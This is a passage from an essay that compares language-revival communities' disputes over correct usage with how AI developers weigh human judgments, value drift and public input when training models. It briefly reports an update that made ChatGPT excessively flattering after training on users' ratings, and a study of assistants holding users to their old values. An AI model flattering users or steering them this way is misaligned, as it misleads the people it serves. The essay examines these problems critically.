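Nineteenth-century speakers apparently managed without this distinction, so the change departs from the corpus. But it solves a problem its makers could name, and it extends a pattern Kaurna already had. Revivalists of the neighboring language, Narungga, dropped the ergative altogether, so Narungga now treats subjects and objects much as English does. Amery doesn't give their reasons, and the simpler system may well be easier to learn. But the influence of English as a first language would produce the same result, so it's hard to tell whether the revivalists made a considered choice or followed an English habit. A developer has the same difficulty when a labeling model's verdict on a new case matches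 a leaning the model already had.

### Words that nobody would explain

The South Australian posters with supposedly Kaurna words show the problem with leaving out the reasons. One used *warrirkkuttinya* for "respecting". The missionaries' work contains no word with the sequence *rkk*, and Amery could only guess that someone had blended a verb for seeking with one for being industrious, neither of which has much to do with respect. Another poster used *mattanyaitpinya* for "righting". This seems to start with the word for "owner", and its ending resembles one found in men's names, which would make it something like "father of Mattanya".

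Amery requires people to explain a new word and justify it, by historical precedent or in some other way. Allowing other justifications is important because the new pronoun endings had little precedent, but there was a good reason for them. An explanation also makes mistakes easier to find. Amery could correct the poster word for "recognition" because its construction was clear.

Someone also has to check the explanations. Amery notes in *Monitoring the use of Kaurna* that people handled requests for names and translations case by case until a Kaurna language group took on the job in 2002.

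### Principles and precedents

Courts regularly decide cases that no lawmaker foresaw. In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo (2026) argues that judges and AI models have much the same task, since both apply general principles and past decisions to new facts. Caputo draws on two legal scholars, Ronald Dworkin and Cass Sunstein, who disagree about where to start.

Dworkin's ideal judge starts by listing rules that could decide the case. The judge discards any that conflict with most of the important past decisions or that express no principle of justice. From those that remain, the judge picks the rule that puts the whole body of law in the best moral light. For the Sunday messages, the candidates might be:

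1. Write anything the user wants to send to their family.
2. Never write in the user's name.
3. Write a message only if the user will read it before it goes out.

The second rule fails because most labelers wanted the model to write the letter. The first and third both fit the recorded choices about letters, since the user could always read the letter before sending it, so the choice between them depends on the judge's own sense of what is best. Dworkin conceded that this comes down to "feel or instinct rather than analysis". A model's nearest thing to instinct is what it learned in earlier training, including leanings like those that differ between Llama and Gemma reward models.

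Sunstein prefers to stay close to decided cases. People can agree that a new case resembles an old one, and agree on a narrow rule that covers both, without sharing any deeper theory. He also worries that judges can use a broad principle to justify almost anything. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes upheld compulsory sterilization by appealing to the general welfare. Sunstein objects that Holmes never tested that principle against narrower ones that explained the earlier cases equally well. But people also need guidance in drawing analogies, because any two cases are alike in countless ways. The Sunday messages, for example, resemble both the letter and forgery.

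Caputo proposes combining the two approaches. Members of the public would choose principles, a model would generate borderline cases, and people would judge those cases and explain their judgments. Those judgments would guide later decisions. Higher-level principles would settle conflicts, for example by protecting minorities when a majority would ignore them. Caputo offers this as an idea for researchers to test. In court, lawyers argue both sides and rulings can be appealed, but a model might answer thousands of requests of a new kind before anyone objects to its first answer.

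An experiment with written values supports the emphasis on cases. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained four open models on one value at a time from Anthropic's constitution for Claude and measured how this changed the models' adherence to other values. Similarity between the values' written descriptions hardly predicted these side effects, with a correlation of 0.05 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Comparing example answers that followed or violated each value worked much better, and the best methods, which used the models' internal activations, reached 0.45. A program compared the descriptions, so a careful human reader might have done better. Even so, a developer shouldn't expect to predict how a model will handle new cases from the wording of the principle it was trained on.

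### A procedure for new judgments

A developer could adapt Amery's requirement for models by applying it to each new type of request, since checking every request would take too long.

First, the developer searches the record for the closest judgments, just as Kaurna teachers search the missionaries' sentences before making up a new one. For the Sunday messages, suppose the search finds the letter, which most labelers favored, and a request for a forged doctor's note to an employer, which nearly all of them rejected.

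The labeling model then proposes a verdict and explains its reasoning. It might propose that the assistant refuse to reply in secret but offer drafts for the user to approve. Drafts would be like the letter because the user decides what to say, while secret replies would be more like the doctor's note because they mislead someone about who is writing.

Next, a person checks that the judgments cited in the explanation exist in the record and that the labelers' recorded reasons support how the model uses those judgments. This check is worthwhile even if the explanation isn't what produced the verdict, just as Amery can test a new word against the documented rules whatever its inventor was thinking.

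The developer also applies the proposed rule to old cases. A rule that the assistant must never mislead a relative would forbid helping with a surprise party, which labelers may have approved. Such a rule would overturn existing judgments as well as fill a gap, so it needs the kind of discussion that Kaurna people had about their pronouns.

Amery sorts Kaurna forms into those that are clearly right, those that are plausible and those that are clearly wrong. A developer can do the same with proposed verdicts and spend the money for human labels on the plausible ones. Suppose 50 labelers judge four versions of the request about the father:

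| Version of the request | Labelers in favor |
|---|---|
| The assistant replies by itself, and the father doesn't know | 11 of 50 |
| The user approves each reply, and the father doesn't know | 38 of 50 |
| The assistant replies by itself, and the father knows | 35 of 50 |
| The user approves each reply, and the father knows | 43 of 50 |

These invented results support the model's verdict but not the rule that the user must read every message, because 35 of the 50 labelers accept unread replies if the father knows about them. A better rule would require either the user's approval or the father's knowledge. Some labelers may agree with that rule because they object to deceiving the father, and others because they think a reply the user never sees isn't really from the user. The margin of error for 50 labelers is up to 14 percentage points, so the difference between 38 and 35 could be chance,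 but the difference between 11 and 35 is far too large to be chance.

Caputo points out that in existing methods of this kind, experts choose which features of a case to vary, and so decide in advance what could make a difference. The developer can avoid this by first asking labelers for their reasons and varying the features they mention.

Finally, the developer stores the verdict with its date and explanation, and marks it as provisional. The developer can add the 50 labelers' answers to the record, but not the labeling model's proposal. If people later reject the verdict, the developer also has to remove the training examples based on it. Otherwise the mistake will remain in the training data.

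### Assistants that hold people to their old values

When people change their minds about a familiar case, an AI model may keep following their old views and even slow the change. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) study this problem using a mathematical model of a society where everyone has a personal AI assistant and social conditions keep changing.

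For a single value, three numbers describe the situation. V is the user's position, M is the position the assistant attributes to the user, and E is the position that best suits current conditions. At every step the assistant updates its picture of the user:

new M = M + λ × (V − M)

The user is pulled both toward that picture and toward what experience teaches:

new V = V + α × (M − V) + w × (E − V)

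Here λ is how quickly the assistant learns about the user, and w is how quickly the user learns from experience. α, called "alignment strength" in the paper, is how strongly the assistant influences the user, not how well it understands them. The full model also includes the influence of friends and some random exploration.

Suppose V and M are both 0 when conditions change and E jumps to 1. With the paper's default learning values (w = 0.05 and λ = 0.1), a user whose assistant has no influence gets 90% of the way to the new position in 45 steps. This takes 98 steps with α at 0.1 and 286 with α at 0.5, because the assistant keeps pulling the user back toward their old position. Raising the assistant's learning rate, λ, to 0.5 removes most of this delay, cutting the 286 steps to 93.

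The paper's simulations of 1,000 users followed the same pattern. Recovery from a sudden change took longer as α rose, and the delay grew sharply when α was above 0.25 and λ below 0.1.

If conditions change steadily instead, the user never quite catches up. When E moves by v at each step, the user ends up behind it by

lag = v × (α + λ) / (λ × w)

At the default speed of 0.002 per step, the lag is 0.04 with no influence from the assistant, 0.08 when α is 0.1, and 0.24 when α is 0.5. But the gap between the user and the assistant is v/λ, or 0.02, for any α. Users would therefore find a strongly influential assistant as in tune with them as a weakly influential one, even as user and assistant both fell far behind. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap, and a developer who measured only whether users agreed with their assistants would miss it.

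Society may change more slowly if its institutions follow what people value. In one extension of the model, where institutions respond to people as quickly as people learn from experience, an α of 0.1 cuts the pace of social change from one half of its outside rate to one third, and an α of 0.5 cuts it to one seventh.

These results depend heavily on the model's assumptions. The assistant's influence can only pull people toward their past, and can't help them learn or think through a change, so unsurprisingly, any amount of influence is harmful under the paper's theorem for steady change. The paper also describes strongly influenced users as trapped after a large shock, but that simulation lasted only 150 steps. In the two equations above, the user eventually reaches the new position as long as conditions stop changing and the assistant keeps learning. The study has no data on how strongly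 real assistants influence people, so it can't show how long the delay would be in practice.

If the assistant never learns (λ = 0), the user stops where the two pulls balance, at w / (w + α) of the way to the new position. That is one third of the way when α is 0.1 and 9% when α is 0.5. This case is the closest to a model that developers train on the record once and never update.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest reducing the assistant's influence whenever the user's values are far from those that suit current conditions. The assistant also has to learn faster during that time, or it will pull the user back based on an outdated picture when its influence returns. But nobody can observe which values suit current conditions, and they acknowledge that developers would need some indirect sign.

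### Giving old judgments less weight

Dates are much easier to observe. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, propose a version of direct preference optimization (DPO) that gives older comparisons less influence on training. Each comparison gets the weight

weight = γ^age

where age is the time since the newest comparisons and γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9 a year, a five-year-old judgment counts for 59% as much as a new one, and a ten-year-old judgment for about 35%.

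The researchers tested this method, non-stationary DPO, on a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. They spread comparisons over 100 time steps and changed the labels partway through by switching from one reward model to another. When the switch came late and reversed most of the labels, non-stationary DPO predicted the latest preferences up to 20 percentage points more accurately than standard methods. When preferences didn't change, it did as well as ordinary DPO. In another test, survey answers moved gradually from those typical of the United States to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil. Non-stationary DPO was right more than 60% of the time, compared with about 55% for standard methods. Simply adding the date to each prompt hardly helped.

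All the changes in these tests were artificial. In one set, the researchers also chose γ using the timing of the switch, which a developer wouldn't know in advance.

More importantly, the method needs recent judgments, and its theory assumes some data from every time step. Suppose the record has 1,000 judgments about the letter, all ten years old, and 600 of them favor it. At a weight of about 0.35 each, they count as about 350 judgments, of which 210 favor the letter. The share in favor is still 60% because every weight was reduced equally, so the method can't show whether people have since changed their minds.

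Suppose the developer collects 200 new judgments, and only 40% favor the letter. If all 1,200 judgments count equally, support is 57%. With γ at 0.9, it is 53%. Lowering γ to 0.8 cuts the weight of the old judgments to 11% and brings support to 47%. The new judgments alone give 40%, but with a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. A lower γ follows the change more closely but relies on fewer people.

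Discounting judgments by age can defeat its purpose when the data includes AI feedback. If the developer adds 1,000 new AI labels to 1,000 old human judgments and discounts everything by age, the human share of the total weight falls from one half to about one quarter. Yet the model that produced the new labels may have learned its values from text as old as the human judgments. The developer should therefore discount human judgments only relative to newer human judgments, and set the human share of the total weight separately.

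Using one value of γ for the whole record would also discard too much. If people have changed their minds about estrangement but not about threats, old judgments about threats are still as good as new ones. Before discounting old judgments on a topic, the developer can have new labelers judge the same comparisons, as in the test for drift, with a sample large enough to distinguish a change in values from short-term inconsistency.

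### When a newer judgment may be worse

Both papers treat the latest values as the target. Son and colleagues score their method on how well it predicts the newest labels. Tomašev and colleagues assume that the values that suit current conditions are the right ones, but they acknowledge that this assumption fails if, for example, society is moving toward weaker protection of human rights. In that case, a strong pull toward older values could protect people. An assistant that delays a good change by 50 steps would delay a bad one equally, because the same equations apply to both.

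A developer deciding whether to follow a change in people's judgments can learn more from why it happened than from when. Suppose support for the letter has fallen from 60% to 40% because people have learned something new about how estrangements turn out. They may care about the user as much as ever, and the developer then has good reason to follow the change. Dworkin makes a similar point about courtesy, which people once showed by taking off their hats. The custom can change while the value behind it stays the same.

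Support could also have fallen because people now believe that children owe their parents loyalty whatever happens. That would be a change in the value itself, and more data about estrangement can't show whether it is an improvement. Or a chatbot's advice may have swayed them, in which case the new judgments partly reflect the model's output. The share in favor is 40% in all three cases, so the developer has to ask people why they chose as they did.

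A developer that judges people's reasons risks following only the changes it approves of, as Fargher did with Manx. Keeping the old judgments isn't neutral either, since it favors whoever answered first. Tomašev and colleagues cite the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who argues that people whose values change should give some weight to their past, present and future selves. Giving older judgments less weight can balance past and present selves, but nobody can collect judgments from future ones.

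A reasonable compromise depends on who a mistake would harm. The letter mainly concerns the user and the father, and the user can always ask for a different answer, so the developer can give newer judgments more weight once a large enough sample confirms the change. If a change would remove protection from people who had no part in the request, such as a minority that the majority has come to dislike, the developer should require much stronger reasons before following it.

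Either way, the developer should reduce the weight of old judgments only during training and keep the originals, with their dates and reasons. If opinion about the letter returns to what it was in five years, the developer can restore the old judgments' weight.

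## Who decides what counts as correct

A developer who restores or removes the weight given to an old judgment about the letter to the father is deciding whose view counts. So did whoever chose the labelers, wrote the constitution and set limits on what users may ask for. Communities that revived a language have argued over similar powers for decades and have tried several ways of dividing them.

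### Checking every sentence against the old sources

Amery wants Kaurna speakers to check every sentence against the nineteenth-century documents until the language has native speakers again. From then on, the native speakers' usage becomes the standard, even where it differs from those documents. Amery expects their Kaurna to be simpler and more regular than the old language, with some English influence, and considers this normal language change.

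The rule suits a language whose teachers are all still learning it. Two teachers who disagree about a word ending can check the documents instead of one deferring to the other. They can also use the documents to catch mistakes that everyone in the room makes because they all grew up with English.

Deciding what counts as correct is harder when a language allows more than one answer. Kaurna speakers preferred to put the verb last but could also use the English order of subject, verb and object. A text that always uses the English order shows English influence, though no single sentence in it is wrong. Amery considers it debatable whether anyone should correct such a text.

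The first native speakers will learn Kaurna from parents who learned it from today's teaching materials, so the people who write those materials are already shaping the standard those speakers will set. Amery's condition for handing the standard over to native speakers is that Kaurna once again passes naturally from one generation to the next, but he doesn't say how many families that would take.

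In *Stop, revive, survive*, Zuckermann and Walsh (2011) drew lessons from Hebrew for Aboriginal languages and warned against purism, a warning Amery disputes. Times Higher Education's *Sleeping beauties awake* explains the reasoning behind the warning, which is that anyone who revives a language will mix it with their own mother tongue and that of the people who documented it, so a community should embrace the mixture. This spares learners a standard that none of them can meet. Sallabank reports that older speakers on Guernsey make remarks such as "They'll never pronounce it like we do", which can put learners off.

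Amery thinks Zuckermann accepts English influence too early, because a child who hears good recordings may never pick up the English r. Both expect future Kaurna to be a mixture, but they disagree about what teachers should aim for in the meantime, and Amery has the better argument. Similarly, a labeling model will probably leave some trace of its leanings in every model it helps train. A developer can accept that without adding those leanings to the constitution, where they would become the target for the next round.

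### Two camps on one Manx committee

Manx speakers have recordings of native speakers, but few treat them as the final authority on correct Manx. *Sociolinguistic vitality of Manx after extreme language shift* (Ó hIfearnáin, 2015) describes a 2003 survey of the most fluent speakers. Known speakers named others, who named more until no new names came up, and 34 of the 55 people listed answered the survey. Only two thought it essential for good Manx to follow the last native speakers, and nine gave those speakers little or no importance. One person said that the Manx on the old recordings was mostly no better than today's, and that the old speakers didn't talk about modern life.

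In practice, today's fluent speakers decide what counts as correct. This helps learners, who can ask them about any subject and get an answer. But the people on the list had vouched for one another, and most of them taught. Adult learners tend to take their own teacher as their model, and some of the leading speakers now hold publicly funded language posts. Ó hIfearnáin describes many of them as gatekeepers.

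These speakers disagree about how much English influence Manx should keep. Lewin distinguishes purists, who remove English influence even where native speakers had accepted it, from authenticists, who follow attested usage, including its English loanwords. A purist can argue that the last native speakers used English words because English was displacing Manx, so copying them preserves the damage. An authenticist can reply that nobody alive has heard undamaged Manx, so the purist is following personal taste.

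Members of both camps sit on Coonceil ny Gaelgey, the official translation and terminology committee. Lewin reports no explicit factions and no separately named varieties of Manx. People who disagree about what makes a form correct can still agree on a particular word, just as judges in Sunstein's account can agree on a ruling without sharing a theory.

The community's small size may have helped keep the peace as much as the committee did. Language professionals estimated in 2010 that there were about a hundred highly fluent speakers, and until shortly before then nearly all of them had known one another. A company with hundreds of millions of users can't rely on people knowing one another to keep disagreements civil.

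### Rival versions of Cornish

Many Manx revivalists regard Cornish as a warning. At least a century passed between the last speakers of Cornish and its revival, and the surviving texts span several centuries, so people who all wanted to follow the record could still choose different periods. *Language planning as warrant of authenticity* (Enguehard, 2014) explains that Henry Jenner based his work on the late language, while Robert Morton Nance based Unified Cornish on medieval texts. Ken George added another variety, Kernewek Kemmyn, in the second half of the twentieth century. Revivalists cannot determine from the texts whether it matters more that the late language was the last anyone spoke or that the medieval language has a larger literature.

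Nance also changed the language he was trying to follow. Medieval Cornish had one word, *nija*, for both "to fly" and "to swim". Nance and a colleague gave both meanings in their 1934 dictionary, but they also offered a new word for swimming, probably because English has separate words for the two.

Enguehard proposes that a pronunciation is authentic if it developed from the oldest known form through regular sound changes. English speakers find the medieval vowel heard in French *tu* difficult, and users of Kernewek Kemmyn generally replace it with the vowel in "cut". But Cornish speakers of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries had already replaced it with "ee". By Enguehard's test, "ee" is authentic because Cornish speakers made that change themselves, whereas learners take the vowel in "cut" from English spelling. Applied to a model, the test would allow a departure from the record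 only if people's own later judgments had changed in the same way.

Schools and public bodies needed a single spelling, and in 2008 the Cornish Language Partnership, which brought the rival groups together, adopted a compromise called the Standard Written Form. It permits certain variants, such as *penn* from medieval Cornish and *pedn* from later Cornish for "head". Some critics rejected it and published a spelling of their own. A review that began in 2013 led to revisions.

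The compromise was possible because a reader can understand either spelling. *What Do We Revitalise?* (Olko and Sallabank, 2021) describes how Corsica recognizes several varieties of its language as equally important and lets learners choose. In Jersey, by contrast, language teaching concentrates on one accent, and some of the others are disappearing. For the original request about the father, a developer can follow the Corsican example by offering both a letter and the name of a counselor. But an assistant that replies to the father either deceives him or doesn't, and a developer can't treat both as correct.

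### A Hebrew academy that speakers can ignore

Hebrew has millions of native speakers and an official body that has had to accommodate them. A volunteer committee began work on the language in Jerusalem in 1889. After a long interruption, it resumed in 1904 and supplied everyday words, such as those for "watch" and "pencil". Bar-Acher (1998), in *Fonctions et activités de l'Académie de la langue hébraïque*, explains that the committee needed some authority because each school might otherwise have invented its own word. In 1953 Israel's parliament replaced the committee with the Academy of the Hebrew Language, of which Bar-Acher was president.

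Specialists and Academy members draft a list of technical terms, outside experts comment on it, and the full Academy debates the disputed terms. The minister of education then signs the list. By 1998 the committee and the Academy had standardized more than 100,000 terms, including old words with new meanings. Government agencies have to follow the Academy's decisions, but according to the Academy of the Hebrew Language's *About the Academy*, the decisions apply only to written texts and formal speeches.

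Hebrew speakers have sometimes overruled the Academy of the Hebrew Language. The Academy derived a word for "application", *hehala*, from an existing verb, but the public already said *yissum*, which the Academy considered ungrammatical. *Yissum* prevailed, and the Academy approved it. The same has happened with grammar. The main example in *Realistic prescriptivism* (Zuckermann, 2008) is "ten shekels", for which the rules require *asara shkalim* but most Israelis say *eser shekel*. In 2004, a politician called such usage monstrous and urged citizens to fight it. Zuckermann argues that the Academy has begun to adapt its rulings to native speakers it once regarded as lazy.

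Nobody has a reliable figure for how many of the Academy's words have caught on. Hakmon (2019), in *Hebrew as a Cultural Language*, questioned 20 adults by telephone about words the Academy had introduced between 2010 and 2017 that were meant to be easy to understand. Depending on how a word was formed, 65% to 90% of the answers showed that people understood it, but only 1% to 15% showed they used it.

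Those figures come from a small pilot study and may have been collected too early. The Academy of the Hebrew Language's *How a Word is Born* says that *meda*, "information", dates from 1959 but became common in speech only in the 1990s. It would have looked like a failure in a 1967 survey. Other words disappear for good or change their meaning. Barak Dan, the Academy's academic secretary, says in JNS's *To refer to ‘deep state,’ Israel’s official Hebrew-language authority coined ‘shadow state’* that *michlalah* was once proposed as a word for "university" but now means "college", and that "millions of Hebrew speakers ultimately determine which coined terms survive".

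Schneider reports in *For Israel’s language czar, reviving Hebrew means bringing it down* that since about 2005 the Academy has asked the public to comment on every new word for general use, around 200 a year, before it decides. When a committee discussed vocabulary that affects LGBT people, about ten members of that community attended. They objected to a term for a stepbrother because part of it can mean "deviating", and the committee replaced it with one that means "integrated".

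The survey *Prescriptive activity in Modern Hebrew* finds that planned and native ideals of correct Hebrew have competed since before the First World War and that both are still active.

 The arrangement has lasted largely because the Academy's mistakes cost so little. Nobody needed permission to say *yissum*.

### Who holds these powers over a model

Users of a chatbot can't overrule its developer in that way. If a model stops writing letters to estranged fathers, users can rephrase the request or switch to another product, but they can't change how the model answers everyone else. They can veto a company's rules only if someone has deliberately built a way for them to do it.

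Paid annotators come closest to native speakers, because they react to particular answers instead of stating general rules. But the company chooses the annotators. According to *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022), OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and selected them partly by how closely their rankings matched those of its own researchers. This screens out careless annotators, but it can also exclude careful ones who disagree with the researchers. As with the fluent Manx speakers, people already in the group helped decide who else could join.

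The company that writes the constitution has a reasonable claim to that role, because it is responsible for what it sells and can refuse to follow a majority that wants to mistreat a minority. But the same company also picks the annotators, writes their instructions and decides whether the model has passed its tests, which is more control than the Academy of the Hebrew Language has ever had over Hebrew.

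Some companies have consulted the public. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) describe the exercise in *Collective Constitutional AI*. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Software sorted them into two groups with different voting patterns, and the organizers favored statements that both groups supported. The score they used is roughly

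consensus = share agreeing in group 1 × share agreeing in group 2

A statement supported by 60% of each group scores 0.36. A statement supported by 80% of one group and 40% of the other scores 0.32, even though overall support is the same if the groups are equal in size. The method makes it harder for one group to outvote the other. It also tends to leave out the questions that divide people, so a constitution written this way may offer little guidance about the father.

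The public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own by about half. It emphasized objectivity and accessibility for people with disabilities more than Anthropic's did. The researchers trained one model on each constitution, and the two performed equally well on tests of language, mathematics and helpfulness. The model trained on the public's version showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories, such as age and disability. On contentious topics, it tended to recast the question positively rather than refuse. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024, it added a principle from the exercise about respecting disability rights to the model's constitution.

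In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people in various countries to rank chatbot answers, and compared their choices with its Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should behave. People mostly agreed with the rules. OpenAI changed some passages where they didn't, and declined or postponed other changes. In both exercises the company set the questions and decided what to do with the answers, so the public's input wasn't binding.

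Users know their own situation better than any panel does. Unlike the labelers, the user who wants to write to the father has lived with him. But training on users' approval can reward the wrong things. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. It later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened another signal that kept flattery in check. Users' ratings also leave out everyone else an answer affects, including the father who would receive the letter.

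The last candidate is the model itself, which can compare thousands of judgments without tiring and may detect a conflict between two principles before any person does. Anthropic draws on these strengths by asking current Claude models for comments on their constitution, but doesn't give them the final decision. If a model's own output became the standard, no test could show that the model had drifted. Even long training on human values doesn't give a model the right that the first native speakers of Kaurna will one day have to depart from the record. Those children will belong to the community whose language it is, whereas developers want a model to follow other people's values.

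### Whether agreement can make a judgment right

If most Hebrew speakers say *eser shekel*, their usage makes the phrase correct, at least in conversation. The Academy of the Hebrew Language can point out that older texts use a different form, but it can't show that the speakers have misunderstood a fact about ten shekels. Values seem different, because many societies once accepted slavery and few people today think that this made it right.

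Philosophers disagree about what makes a value judgment correct. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports a 2020 survey in which 62% of philosophers accepted or leaned toward moral realism, the view that there are moral facts, and 26% favored anti-realism. Realists usually hold that these facts don't depend on what people happen to agree on. Gilbert Harman, a moral relativist, argued that moral judgments make sense only in relation to an implicit agreement within a group. T. M. Scanlon proposed that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject.

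Suppose 60% of people favor writing the letter to the father. A relativist might use the result to help show what the group has agreed to, though a 40% minority makes any agreement doubtful. Someone who follows Scanlon would want to hear the father's objection instead of counting votes. A realist would treat the vote as, at best, evidence of what is correct.

The quality of that evidence depends on the voters. The Marquis de Condorcet worked out the mathematics in 1785. If 1,001 people vote independently and each has a 55% chance of being right, the majority will be right 99.9% of the time. If each person's chance is 45%, the majority will be wrong just as often. A large panel therefore magnifies a small tendency to be right or wrong, and the developer can't tell from the votes which tendency the panel has. The calculation also no longer applies if a chatbot has influenced all of the voters,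 because their votes aren't independent.

Correct usage in language is decided less democratically than this contrast implies. O'Rourke, Pujolar and Ramallo (2015) argue in *New speakers of minority languages* that linguists have relied on native speakers as models of correct usage without ever agreeing on who counts as one. They trace the idea of the native speaker to nineteenth-century nationalism, which tied a language to birth and territory. Somebody had to decide whose usage counted before usage could set a standard, and that decision was partly political.

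Custom also settles some questions about a chatbot's answers, much as it does in language. People who share a custom can't all be wrong about whether it is rude to end a letter to one's father with "Regards." It is harder to say the same about whether an assistant may deceive him every Sunday. A developer can see that a vote should count for more on the first question than on the second without resolving the philosophical dispute.

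### Dividing the authority

Hebrew's arrangement suggests giving different people the last word on different matters. The Academy decides what government documents contain, and speakers decide what they say to each other. A similar division for a model might look like this:

| Question | Who decides first | Who can change the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Which acceptable answer the user gets | The user | The user, at any time |
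| What is polite or customary | Labelers who share the custom | Newer labelers |
| How a principle applies to a new kind of request | Labelers, after the labeling model proposes a verdict | An appeal panel |
| Which principles the constitution contains | The company, after consulting a public panel | A later panel, with the company's reply published |
| What protects people outside the conversation | The company, with published reasons | An independent body |

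The labeling model can propose labels, but it never decides which are correct. The record has no row because it is evidence for whoever decides. As with Kaurna, the record should carry the most weight when no living person is available to ask, but a developer can usually ask someone.

Appeals matter most for people who aren't users. Suppose the father learns that an assistant has been answering his Sunday messages, and complains. The developer can't discuss the user's conversations with him, but it can review the rule for such replies. If the assistant broke the rule, the developer corrects the assistant. If it followed the rule, a panel of new labelers hears the arguments for and against the rule, including those of parents in his position. The panel can keep the rule, narrow it or replace it.

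The company then has a fixed period, perhaps 60 days, to adopt the result or publish its reasons for refusing. The Academy can take months or years to approve a word because speakers manage without one. But an assistant will keep answering messages while the panel deliberates, so during an appeal it should only offer drafts for the user to approve. A hundred appeals a year, each with a panel of 400 labelers, would cost $200,000 at the $5 a label assumed earlier.

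Revision shouldn't depend on complaints alone. A public panel could review the constitution every two years, and the developer could reopen a topic sooner if new labelers' judgments differ from the recorded ones by more than the margin of error. Overturned decisions, like old judgments, should stay in the record with their reasons.

Under this scheme, the company can still ignore everyone. Publishing its reasons may embarrass it, but Hebrew speakers could say *yissum* without having to embarrass the Academy. The independent body would need real power over the company, through a contract or a law, and somebody would have to appoint its members. This would be an improvement because the company would have less control over who decides, but it would not settle who should have that authority.

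The choice of panel is just as contentious. A thousand Americans can't speak for users in Japan or Brazil, where people may see a child's duty to a father differently. Separate panels would respect that difference, but they could give different answers to two users whose fathers behaved the same way. They would also leave open who sets the protections that apply everywhere. A developer could be free to strengthen those protections but need outside approval to weaken them. Strengthening them can still hurt users, though. A rule against using the model to cut off a parent would give the father more protection but leave the user he belittled for years with less help.

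Finally, someone has to decide which row of the table a question belongs in. The user decides about the letter unless the father's distress counts as harm, in which case the independent body does. Whoever sorts the questions can therefore settle many of them before any panel meets. The developer should publish how it sorts them and let people appeal the sorting too.
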